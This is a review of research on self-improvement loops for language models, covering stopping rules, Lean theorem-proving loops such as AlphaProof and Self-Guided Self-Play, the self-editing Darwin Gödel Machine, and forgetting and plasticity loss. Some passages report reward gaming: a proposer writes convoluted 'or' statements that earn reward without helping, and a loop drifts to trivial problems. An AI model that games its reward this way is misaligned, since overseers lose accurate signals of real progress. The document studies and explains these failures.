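If this loop did use true answers, wrong labels can't explain why the model got worse. It was finding fewer ways to solve problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of test problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct methods it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

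The decline did not show up in four common warning signs: reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of how varied the wording was. All four fluctuated without a clear trend. A model can evidently keep varying its wording while its methods become more alike.

### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues propose a different warning sign, which measures how much new material each round produces. After round t − 1, they train a small separate language model, called the proxy, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly the proxy predicts a text x:

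ℓ(x) = −(1/|x|) · Σ_k log M_(t−1)(x_k | x_1, …, x_(k−1)).

Here M_(t−1) is the probability the proxy gives to each token, and |x| is the number of tokens. Text that resembles the previous round has a low ℓ. The learnable information gain of round t is

C_t = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1,

with the same proxy used for both averages. If the new round contains material that the previous one lacked, the proxy usually predicts it worse and C_t is positive.

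If the proxy matched the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain would split into two parts:

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) + [H(p_t) − H(p_(t−1))].

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution p_t has moved from the old one. The second part is the change in entropy, which is positive if the data has become more varied.

Suppose problems differ only in whether they are algebra or geometry. If one round is 90% algebra and the next is half algebra and half geometry, the divergence is 0.74 bits and entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so the gain is 1.27 bits. If the order is reversed, the divergence is 0.53 bits but entropy falls by 0.53 bits, so the gain is zero. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the data has stayed the same or that it has narrowed to part of what was there before, and either is a reason to consider stopping.

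A positive gain is harder to interpret, because new material may be wrong or useless. If the proposer starts writing more nonsense than in the previous round, the proxy will predict it badly and the gain will rise. Despite its name, the measure doesn't test whether the solver can learn anything from the new text.

The stopping rule ends training when the gain, C_t, stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In all six 15-round runs, the gain first fell below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule gave an average score of 46.32, compared with 39.01 after round 15 and 47.15 for the best model saved in each run.

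Checking accuracy on held-out problems worked slightly better, with an average of 47.01, but it requires problems with known answers. The information gain's main advantage is that it doesn't require them. However, the information gain is less reliable when the task changes. In one run that switched from mathematics to programming, the warning from a proxy trained on the mathematics data came two rounds after performance had peaked.

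Wang and colleagues combined the stopping rule with a second change that gives more weight to new material during training. The two changes together raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 50.18 to 53.55. The stopping rule alone raised it to 52.49, so it accounted for most of the improvement.

### Knowing when to stop

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, October 2026) presents another method, which tests whether recent changes are still worthwhile, and applies it to systems that rewrite their own prompts and instruction files. The model's weights stay the same, so these are not self-improvement loops in the sense used here, but the test could work for any loop that compares new and old versions on the same problems.

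For each validation problem, X is +1 if the new version fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a correct one and 0 if nothing changes. The test works like a bet that improvement has stopped. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it, for each problem, by

1 + λ(ε − X),

where ε is the smallest average gain worth having and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose there are 100 problems, ε is 0.01 and λ is 0.4. A new version that changes no results multiplies the stake by 1.004^100, or about 1.49. One that fixes five answers and spoils none multiplies it by about 0.12. Eight rounds without any change would raise the stake from 1 to about 24, past the threshold of 20 at which the system stops.

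Early successes could reduce the stake so much that a later plateau would take a long time to detect. The test therefore starts a new bet every round and stops when any bet reaches the threshold. It uses the start of that bet as its estimate of when worthwhile improvement ended, and returns the version from just before then.

On SearchQA, a question-answering test, the system stopped at round 4 of a planned 40 and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the version chosen by the full run. The shorter run used 91.6% fewer tokens, the largest saving on the three main tests; the smallest was 48.4%.

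Stopping in time preserves a loop's gains and saves computation, but it doesn't help the loop run indefinitely. It keeps the model near the point where the curve of f from the first section meets the diagonal, without raising the curve. Wang and colleagues raised the curve by adding outside material. After their loop had stopped, they trained the model further on questions from public mathematics collections, and its average score rose another 2.12 points.

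A stopping rule can end a loop that would have kept improving forever. If each round takes skill from x to f(x) = x + 1/x, skill has no ceiling, but the gain per round eventually falls below any fixed threshold. Yin and colleagues also assume that once gains become too small, they stay small, so their rule could stop a loop that pauses before improving again. With their usual settings, they guarantee only that the average wait for a false alarm would be at least 20 rounds if every change remained worthwhile. A loop meant to run for thousands of rounds would need a much stricter alarm threshold, and the rule would then take longer to detect a real plateau.

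### Three proposed requirements for lasting improvement

Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round produces more structure for the model to learn, and propose three requirements for this.

The first is that writing and checking problems must be easier than solving them, so that a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from their product can be hard. The difficulty must also match the solver's ability, because the solver would learn nothing from the product of two enormous primes. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier must improve too. Sharing one set of weights doesn't guarantee this, as Absolute Zero's drift to trivial problems shows. Self-Guided Self-Play (Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related failure, in which the proposer learns to exploit its reward.

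The second requirement is growing capacity. A model of fixed size can learn only so much, and a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning can make harder problems unsolvable. R-Zero and Absolute Zero reported results consistent with this, since larger models improved for longer. But those experiments compared models of different sizes rather than enlarging one during training. Size alone may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues estimated learnable structure with a measure called epiplexity, larger solvers found more of it only up to a point. They suggest that beyond that point the models memorised the data instead.

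The third is outside information that the loop retrieves as it runs. The proposer would find documents relevant to the solver's mistakes and turn them into new problems. This goes further than SPICE because the choice of documents would change as the solver improved. The gain Wang and colleagues got from outside questions supports the general idea, though they chose the questions from a prepared pool.

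AlphaZero met the first requirement but not the other two. Its network stayed the same size throughout each run, and its only outside information came from the rules of the game. It may have managed without a growing network or new information because it started from random weights, so it had a lot to learn before its size became a limit, and because the rules of chess and Go define an enormous supply of problems. The second and third requirements may therefore matter mainly for models that have already learned much of what their size and starting material allow.

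Liu and colleagues have not built a loop that meets all three requirements, and they describe their experiments as diagnostic. They acknowledge that the first requirement can currently be met only where answers are easy to check. The third requires a model to identify gaps in its knowledge and turn them into search queries. This could be difficult for a proposer like R-Zero's, whose reward doesn't distinguish a gap in the solver's knowledge from a badly worded question.

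## Long runs with an exact checker: theorem proving and program search

In formal mathematics, a program can check a finished proof step by step, so a language-model loop can have the kind of check on its results that AlphaZero had. Researchers have run a loop with this check for 200 rounds, compared with 15 in the longest runs described in the previous section, but they still needed a supply of problems worth solving.

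### What Lean supplies and what it doesn't

To prove a theorem in Lean, the user states it in Lean's formal language and then applies commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean shows the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. When no goals are left, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof. If proving a theorem is compared to playing Go, the remaining goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and the kernel applies the rules.

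Nagashima (2019), in *Designing Game of Theorems*, pointed out that theorem proving, unlike the games AlphaZero played, has no opponent. Two programs could compete to prove the most theorems from a list of 100, but they would stop improving once both could prove the whole list. Adding Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would not help, because both programs would fail to prove it. They would need statements of intermediate difficulty that lead towards the conjecture. Nagashima suggested taking these from the programs' own partial proofs, but had not yet built such a system.

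A failed proof search is also less informative than a lost game. Every game of Go ends with a result, but a proof search that runs out of time doesn't show whether the statement is false or only hard. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if someone translates a problem incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search tries the suggestions in Lean.

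AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, but only the longest branch counts towards the penalty. If one part takes three tactics and the other takes eight, the penalty is eight points, not eleven. This favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaZero started from random weights, but AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.

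AlphaProof also needed many starting points, because mathematics has no single opening position from which play can reach every problem. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of each problem. With one attempt per problem, the model correctly translated 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. An incorrect translation can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

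During training, a program called the matchmaker chooses a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It gives priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. The matchmaker finds problems of medium difficulty in an existing stock, whereas R-Zero rewards its proposer for writing them. The matchmaker also allows longer searches after failures, up to a limit.

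A buffer of verified proofs and disproofs supplies 90% of AlphaProof's training data, and Mathlib supplies the other 10%. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so it learns tactics only from successes, as STaR does. AlphaZero, by contrast, gets a training target from every search, even in a lost game. AlphaProof still has an advantage over simple filtering, because its search can find proofs that the network would rarely write in one attempt.

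AlphaProof's main run lasted about 1 million training steps and used 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Producing the 80 million statements took more, about 100,000 TPU-days. Performance on unseen problems rose throughout the run, and AlphaProof needed less and less search to reach a given score. By the end, it had proved or disproved most of its training statements, so they were becoming less useful.

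When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by search alone, a Gemini model writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. The most promising variants become starting points for more, which produces hundreds of thousands per problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the original problem and its variants with the same loop.

The table shows the share of problems solved. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, and Putnam is an undergraduate competition.

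| Method and average computing per problem | MiniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many more hard problems but took an enormous amount of compute. The IMO set contains 258 problems, so an average of 500 TPU-days each comes to 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. The table doesn't compare search and training at equal compute, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from learning and how much from the extra compute.

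With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations were correct, so a poorer supply of problems may partly explain the low score.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, which people had translated into Lean by hand. It solved each one after two to three days of training on variants of that problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

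### STP and the problem of worthless theorems

In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025), a language model writes its own Lean statements. The proposer, which writes them, trains on earlier statements that the solver could only just prove, so the statements should get harder as the solver improves. The solver trains on its verified proofs. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the solver attempts the original training theorems as well as the invented ones.

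After generating 51.3 billion tokens, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems. The previous best was 13.1%, from a loop that only filtered its own proofs. Writing new problems therefore helped where filtering alone had run short of successful proofs.

As with Absolute Zero, exact checking did not guarantee that STP's problems were useful. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's statements tended to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting theorems were varied, and that the changing data made training unstable. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) adds that STP used rule-of-thumb filters to remove artificially complicated statements.

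### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replaced such filters with a guide, a copy of the model that scores the proposer's statements. In its loop, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), the proposer, solver and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. The proposer and solver are trained during the run, while the guide's weights stay fixed.

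The loop's targets are a fixed set of 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. In each round, the proposer writes a simpler, related statement for each target the solver has not yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed statement, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.

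The proposer's reward for a statement is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if every attempt fails, or if s is among the highest 30% in the round. The guide's part is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. R_guide can't fall below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero regardless of the other scores.

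If the solver proves a clear, relevant statement in two of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.75. With a relevance of 4, a complexity of 0 and no redundant assumptions, R_guide is 7, so the reward is 5.25. If the solver proves a convoluted statement in one of eight attempts, R_solve is 0.875, but a complexity of 4 reduces the reward to zero. Without the guide, the proposer would have earned more for the convoluted statement.

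SGS kept proving new targets over 200 rounds. It took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated long-run limit of plain reinforcement learning, which trains the solver on the targets alone. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million attempts, and SGS proved nearly 10% of these within 8 million attempts. This last comparison favours SGS because it includes only targets that plain reinforcement learning had failed to prove, and a second run of plain reinforcement learning might have proved some of them too.

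To estimate the limits, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of targets proved at least once after C attempts, R_0 is the initial share, and A is the limit. C_mid is the number of attempts needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For SGS, A is 67.1%, about 7% higher than for plain reinforcement learning.

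This curve levels off by construction, so it can't show whether the loop itself would level off. If the estimate is right, SGS would leave about a third of its targets unproved however long it ran. Some of those may be impossible to prove because of translation errors that the checks missed.

### What happens when parts of the loop are missing

Without the guide, more than 80% of the invented statements eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as those in the targets. Such statements can earn a high reward because the solver only has to prove one alternative but may often fail to find the right one. The proposer produced more statements that the solver could learn from, yet the solver proved fewer targets.

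Without the guide, however, the estimated limit was only 1.6 points lower, at 65.5%, and most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning remained. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, the limit typically varied by 1.1 points, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that.

Giving the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. Without a target or a guide, it wrote many difficult statements, but the loop did no better than plain reinforcement learning, so difficulty alone was not enough to make a problem useful.

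Freezing the proposer prevented it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon learned to prove most of what the proposer wrote. This version beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than both SGS and SGS without the guide. AlphaProof also uses a frozen model to write variants, but only to adapt to particular targets, not for general training.

A collapse in the solver's entropy can also leave the proposer with almost nothing to learn from. This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO. The solver then tended to prove a statement in all eight attempts or in none, and R_solve is zero in both cases. The result was essentially the same as training the solver with CISPO alone. Training the solver only on problems it solved at most half the time kept its entropy stable.

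### Comparing a small model with a much larger one

Bailey and colleagues report that SGS enabled their 7-billion-parameter model to solve more problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem. The smaller one had about 1,600 over 200 rounds, and a problem counted as solved if any of them succeeded. A model with a 0.2% chance of proving a theorem in each attempt has a 0.8% chance of succeeding within four attempts and a 96% chance within 1,600.

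The smaller model overtook the larger one after 6.3 million attempts, including those at invented statements. The larger model made about 13,000 attempts, four at each target. Even if the computing needed for an attempt were proportional to a model's size, SGS would have used about five times as much as the larger model, not counting training.

The smaller model had also trained on these same targets for 200 rounds. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can solve more of a particular set of problems than a larger one if it trains on them for long enough, but not that it is better at mathematics in general. The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is more informative because both methods used the same model, targets and way of counting successes.

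A count of targets proved at least once can never fall, so it would not reveal forgetting. Bailey and colleagues checked for forgetting by measuring how many targets the solver could prove in eight fresh attempts. This number also rose steadily, which is better evidence that the loop was stable.

The researchers helped to keep the training stable. During a long test run, they read the proposer's statements, looked for flaws and changed the guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions penalise conclusions with many unrelated alternatives, the same fault that appeared when the researchers removed the guide. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a rule against a known exploit for 200 rounds, but not that it would discover a new one on its own. The researchers also stopped rewarding proofs that used a tactic called "try", because it often trapped the solver in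 infinite loops.

Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a guide that learns. They suggest training it to recognise which invented statements soon led to a solution of their target. That would give the guide some feedback from Lean, but it would have nothing to learn from until the loop had solved some very hard targets.

SGS also overtook STP after about 1 million attempts on the same targets. Dong and Ma worked on both systems, and the researchers used STP's original code with a learning rate they had tuned for these targets.

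### When the number of proved theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li ask under what conditions a proposer and solver could keep expanding the set of theorems they can prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and connect two theorems if every solver of a given type would have nearly the same chance of proving either. The simplest proposer takes a theorem and moves to one of its neighbours at random. The solver trains on the new theorems, and the process repeats.

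Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially if the network is well connected. For a proposer that chooses evenly among neighbours, this means that some constant κ satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set A of theorems. Here |∂A| is the number of lines leading out of A, and deg(A) is the total number of neighbours of the theorems in A, counted separately for each theorem. In other words, at least a fixed share of the connections must lead to new theorems, however many the solver already knows.

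A branching tree meets this condition. If every theorem has three neighbours and the network contains no loops, a connected set A of n theorems has n + 2 lines leading out of it, which is more than a third of deg(A). A square grid doesn't meet it, because a block of 100 by 100 theorems has only 400 lines leading out, or 1% of its deg(A) of 40,000, and this share shrinks as the block grows. On a grid, a proposer that moves one step at a time can keep finding new theorems forever, but their number can't grow exponentially.

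The proof doesn't show that real mathematics is more like the tree than the grid. It assumes that the solver can learn each new collection of theorems well enough to prove similar ones. It therefore doesn't address how much a network of fixed size can learn, and that limit may be what stops a real loop.

Even exponential growth could be worthless, because a solver can prove endless facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts all the theorems within a certain number of steps of those the solver can already prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are more spread out would have more new ones within reach. Chen and Li's improved proposer chooses neighbours to increase this variety. Like the guide in SGS, it is meant to pick out true statements that are useful to learn, which Lean can't do.

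### Loops that rewrite programs

A system can also improve by changing the program around a language model instead of the model's weights, as the prompt-rewriting systems in the previous section do. It still produces a new version, tests it and builds on the result.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code.

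The system starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, it chooses a parent agent. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, producing a new agent. The system then tests each new agent on 10 programming tasks and gives more tasks to those that do well. Any agent that can still edit code joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

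Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. This lets the system return to an older version when a promising change leads to no further improvement. Two of the best final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

One run of 80 iterations took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. For example, the agents learned to edit specific lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

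Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without some of its parts. When the original agent made all the changes, improvement slowed early, which suggests that better coding agents were better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change could hold back all later versions.

The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

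But repeatedly choosing agents by their scores on the same small set of tasks can make them look better than they are. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points, compared with 16.5 points on the full set. Software tests are also weaker checks than Lean.

The system depends on a score that people supplied, and it can't change how it chooses parents or manages its archive. The frozen language model also limits what any agent can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks develop alongside the agents. The Lean proof agents described in the first section did something similar, and they improved more with a benchmark that kept getting harder than with a fixed one.

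Later systems changed other parts of the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its choices by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, rather than by the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. This removes one fixed part of the loop, but the system still needs a way to tell whether the new procedure is better.

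AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better algorithms instead of better coding agents. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the models then make further changes to high-scoring versions. Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI. A faster algorithm can make the next round of training cheaper, but people still have to express each problem as a score before the search can begin.

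### What published results reveal about training

Since AlphaProof, AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, and Chen and Li mention others that have reportedly helped with open research problems. A proof checked by Lean is strong evidence for its theorem, whatever system wrote it. But outsiders can't tell from the proof how long the system's training loop ran, how many of the loop's problems came from people or how often earlier runs collapsed. AlphaProof's developers published its computing budget, its sources of problems and the proportion of human-written proofs in its training data, so outsiders can at least see how much its loop relied on people.

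Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders learn about self-improvement inside the leading AI companies only from what those companies choose to publish, and that they learn least about the most advanced systems. If companies publish successful runs more readily than failed ones, long loops will look more stable than they are.

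## Damage the score does not show: forgetting, lost plasticity and changed values

Every update in a self-improvement loop changes weights that the model also uses for other things. A model can therefore get better at mathematics round after round while it loses other abilities, becomes slower to learn or stops refusing harmful requests. These changes may not affect its mathematics score.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

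Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both equal to 5. An old task needs a + b to be 10, and a new task needs a to be 7. Training on the new task alone raises a to 7 and leaves b at 5, so the sum is 12 and the network fails the old task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Setting a to 7 and b to 3 would have satisfied both tasks, but no example in the new training data depended on b, so training did not change it.

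AlphaZero had little to forget, because each network started from random weights and learned a single game. Its training batches also mixed positions from many recent games, so most of what it had learned kept coming up. This did not protect what it had learned about positions that recent games no longer reached. ELF OpenGo, for example, got weaker against its own older versions for a time.

A language model starts a loop with thousands of abilities, and the loop usually trains one or two of them. The standard remedy for forgetting the rest is to keep some old data in the training set. Pope, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, cites an experiment in which making old examples 1% of the data preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. He also warns that a buffer of old examples can amplify a bias if past choices about what to keep influence later ones. A buffer of the loop's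 own problems, like the one in R-Diverse, doesn't protect abilities that the loop never trained.

### SEAL writes its own training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists statements that follow from it. The researchers train the model on the passage and the list, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the text. They try five lists for each of 50 passages and train the model to write lists like those that led to the best answers.

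The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after two rounds of this, with either a separate update for each passage or one update covering 200 passages.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's list | 46.3 | 39.4 |
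| Passage and SEAL's list | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Learning to write better lists added 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 points for 200 passages together. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

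Zweiger and colleagues then edited the same weights for one passage after another. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL's reward counts only questions about the current passage, so a list that damages older knowledge does not lower its reward. The researchers suggest penalising such losses. This would mean retesting old passages for every candidate list, and evaluating one list already takes 30 to 45 seconds.

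### Why a model's own answers cause less forgetting

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared GRPO, which trains a model on its own attempts, with fine-tuning on answers from outside. They used each method to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. With GRPO, the benchmark scores barely changed as the model learned the new task. Fine-tuning on outside answers lowered them much more for the same gain on the new task, especially in mathematics.

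In GRPO, unlike in fine-tuning on outside answers, the model writes the answers itself, and training also pushes it away from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers tried two more methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers, much as STaR does, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on both good and bad answers from outside caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong ones.

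Their explanation is that the model's own answers require a smaller change in its behaviour. In the earlier filtering example, the probabilities of a model's two correct methods rose from 20% and 5% to 80% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is then

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.05) = 2 bits.

A model trained on a textbook that always uses the second method would learn to use it every time, a divergence of log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits. Both models would always be right, but the textbook-trained one would have diverged more than twice as much. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are always right, the one produced by perfect filtering diverges least.

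They tested the link with forgetting on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence of the original network from the new one on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse divergence, used in the example above, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%.

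The network forgot least, even compared with reinforcement learning, when the researchers trained it on outside labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original behaviour. Outside data is therefore not harmful in itself. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large change on one task damages others, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

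Although training on its own output can make a model lose rare content, as in model collapse, this result shows that it can also protect abilities outside the training task. That protection may weaken over a long loop, because small changes in each round can add up in the same direction and take the model far from the original.

SEAL's forgetting is consistent with this explanation. The model writes its lists of statements with the passage in its context, and it would seldom write the same statements without the passage. Training on them can therefore require a large change to the model, even though it generated them itself.

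### A dispute over self-distillation

Self-distillation is meant to add new information to a model while changing the model only slightly. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question unaided. The teacher is given the same question with a worked example, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

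On a tool-use task, the worked examples raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats (a unit similar to bits), compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way learned three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill once it began learning the next. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their method still causes some loss of earlier abilities.

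*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees extra information such as feedback on the student's attempt. After training on a set of programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, it scored 56.4% on competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the original model. By the end of the sequence, that score had fallen to 34.4%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%, despite training on tool use.

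Another version updated the teacher at every step by moving its weights 5% of the way towards the student's. Its score collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

Wang and colleagues argue that having the student write the answers isn't enough. The teacher still determines which tokens to reinforce, and it may favour one format or line of argument when many others would succeed. They prove that the teacher's target is at least as far from the original model as the closest target with the same success rate. This is compatible with the earlier SDPO result, because a small extra distance that does little harm on one task could build up over four tasks.

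They undid part of the damage by editing the weights. After the mathematics stage, they kept only the strongest components of the change to each weight matrix and halved them. The score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, but the score on competition problems fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, losing about a quarter of the earlier gain.

### Losing the ability to learn

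Besides forgetting what it already knows, a network can lose plasticity, its ability to learn something new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart. They tested the network on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower its score. With one typical setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

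This happened partly because many hidden units had stopped responding to any input. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If an update makes that total negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and receives no gradient that could make it respond again. The remaining units also became more alike, and the weights grew larger, which can make learning slower and less stable.

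The proposed repair, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. It estimates a unit's usefulness from the size of its output and its outgoing weights. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's current answers. The method protects new units from replacement for a while to give them time to become useful. If it replaces one unit in 10,000 at each step, a layer of 500 units gets a new one every 20 steps. Networks trained this way stayed able to learn throughout the series.

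This damage can occur even with a single task. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and with standard reinforcement learning its performance eventually got worse even when the ground stayed the same. The robot's training data kept changing because its behaviour did, as happens in AlphaZero's self-play.

AlphaZero had one safeguard, a penalty on large weights in its loss function. Dohare and colleagues found that this kind of penalty reduces the loss of plasticity. But AlphaZero's published runs don't show how much plasticity it kept. Its learning rate fell so far that any late slowdown could mean either that the network could no longer learn or that it was only taking smaller steps.

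It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models, which are far larger than the networks in these experiments and usually go through far fewer changes of task. STaR and ReST-EM avoid the problem by going back to the original weights each round, which also prevents forgetting from building up in the weights. But progress then carries over only through the training data, and each new model has to relearn it.

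### Iterated amplification and the aims it has to preserve

A loop can also change what a model tries to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this in *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017), which compares AlphaGo Zero with iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge.

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, perhaps by giving each copy one part of the question and combining the results. This is slower than asking one copy but should give better answers. A new model then learns to produce those answers directly, and in the next round the person works with copies of the new model. The person and the copies correspond to AlphaGo Zero's search, and the new model corresponds to the network that learns to predict the search's moves.

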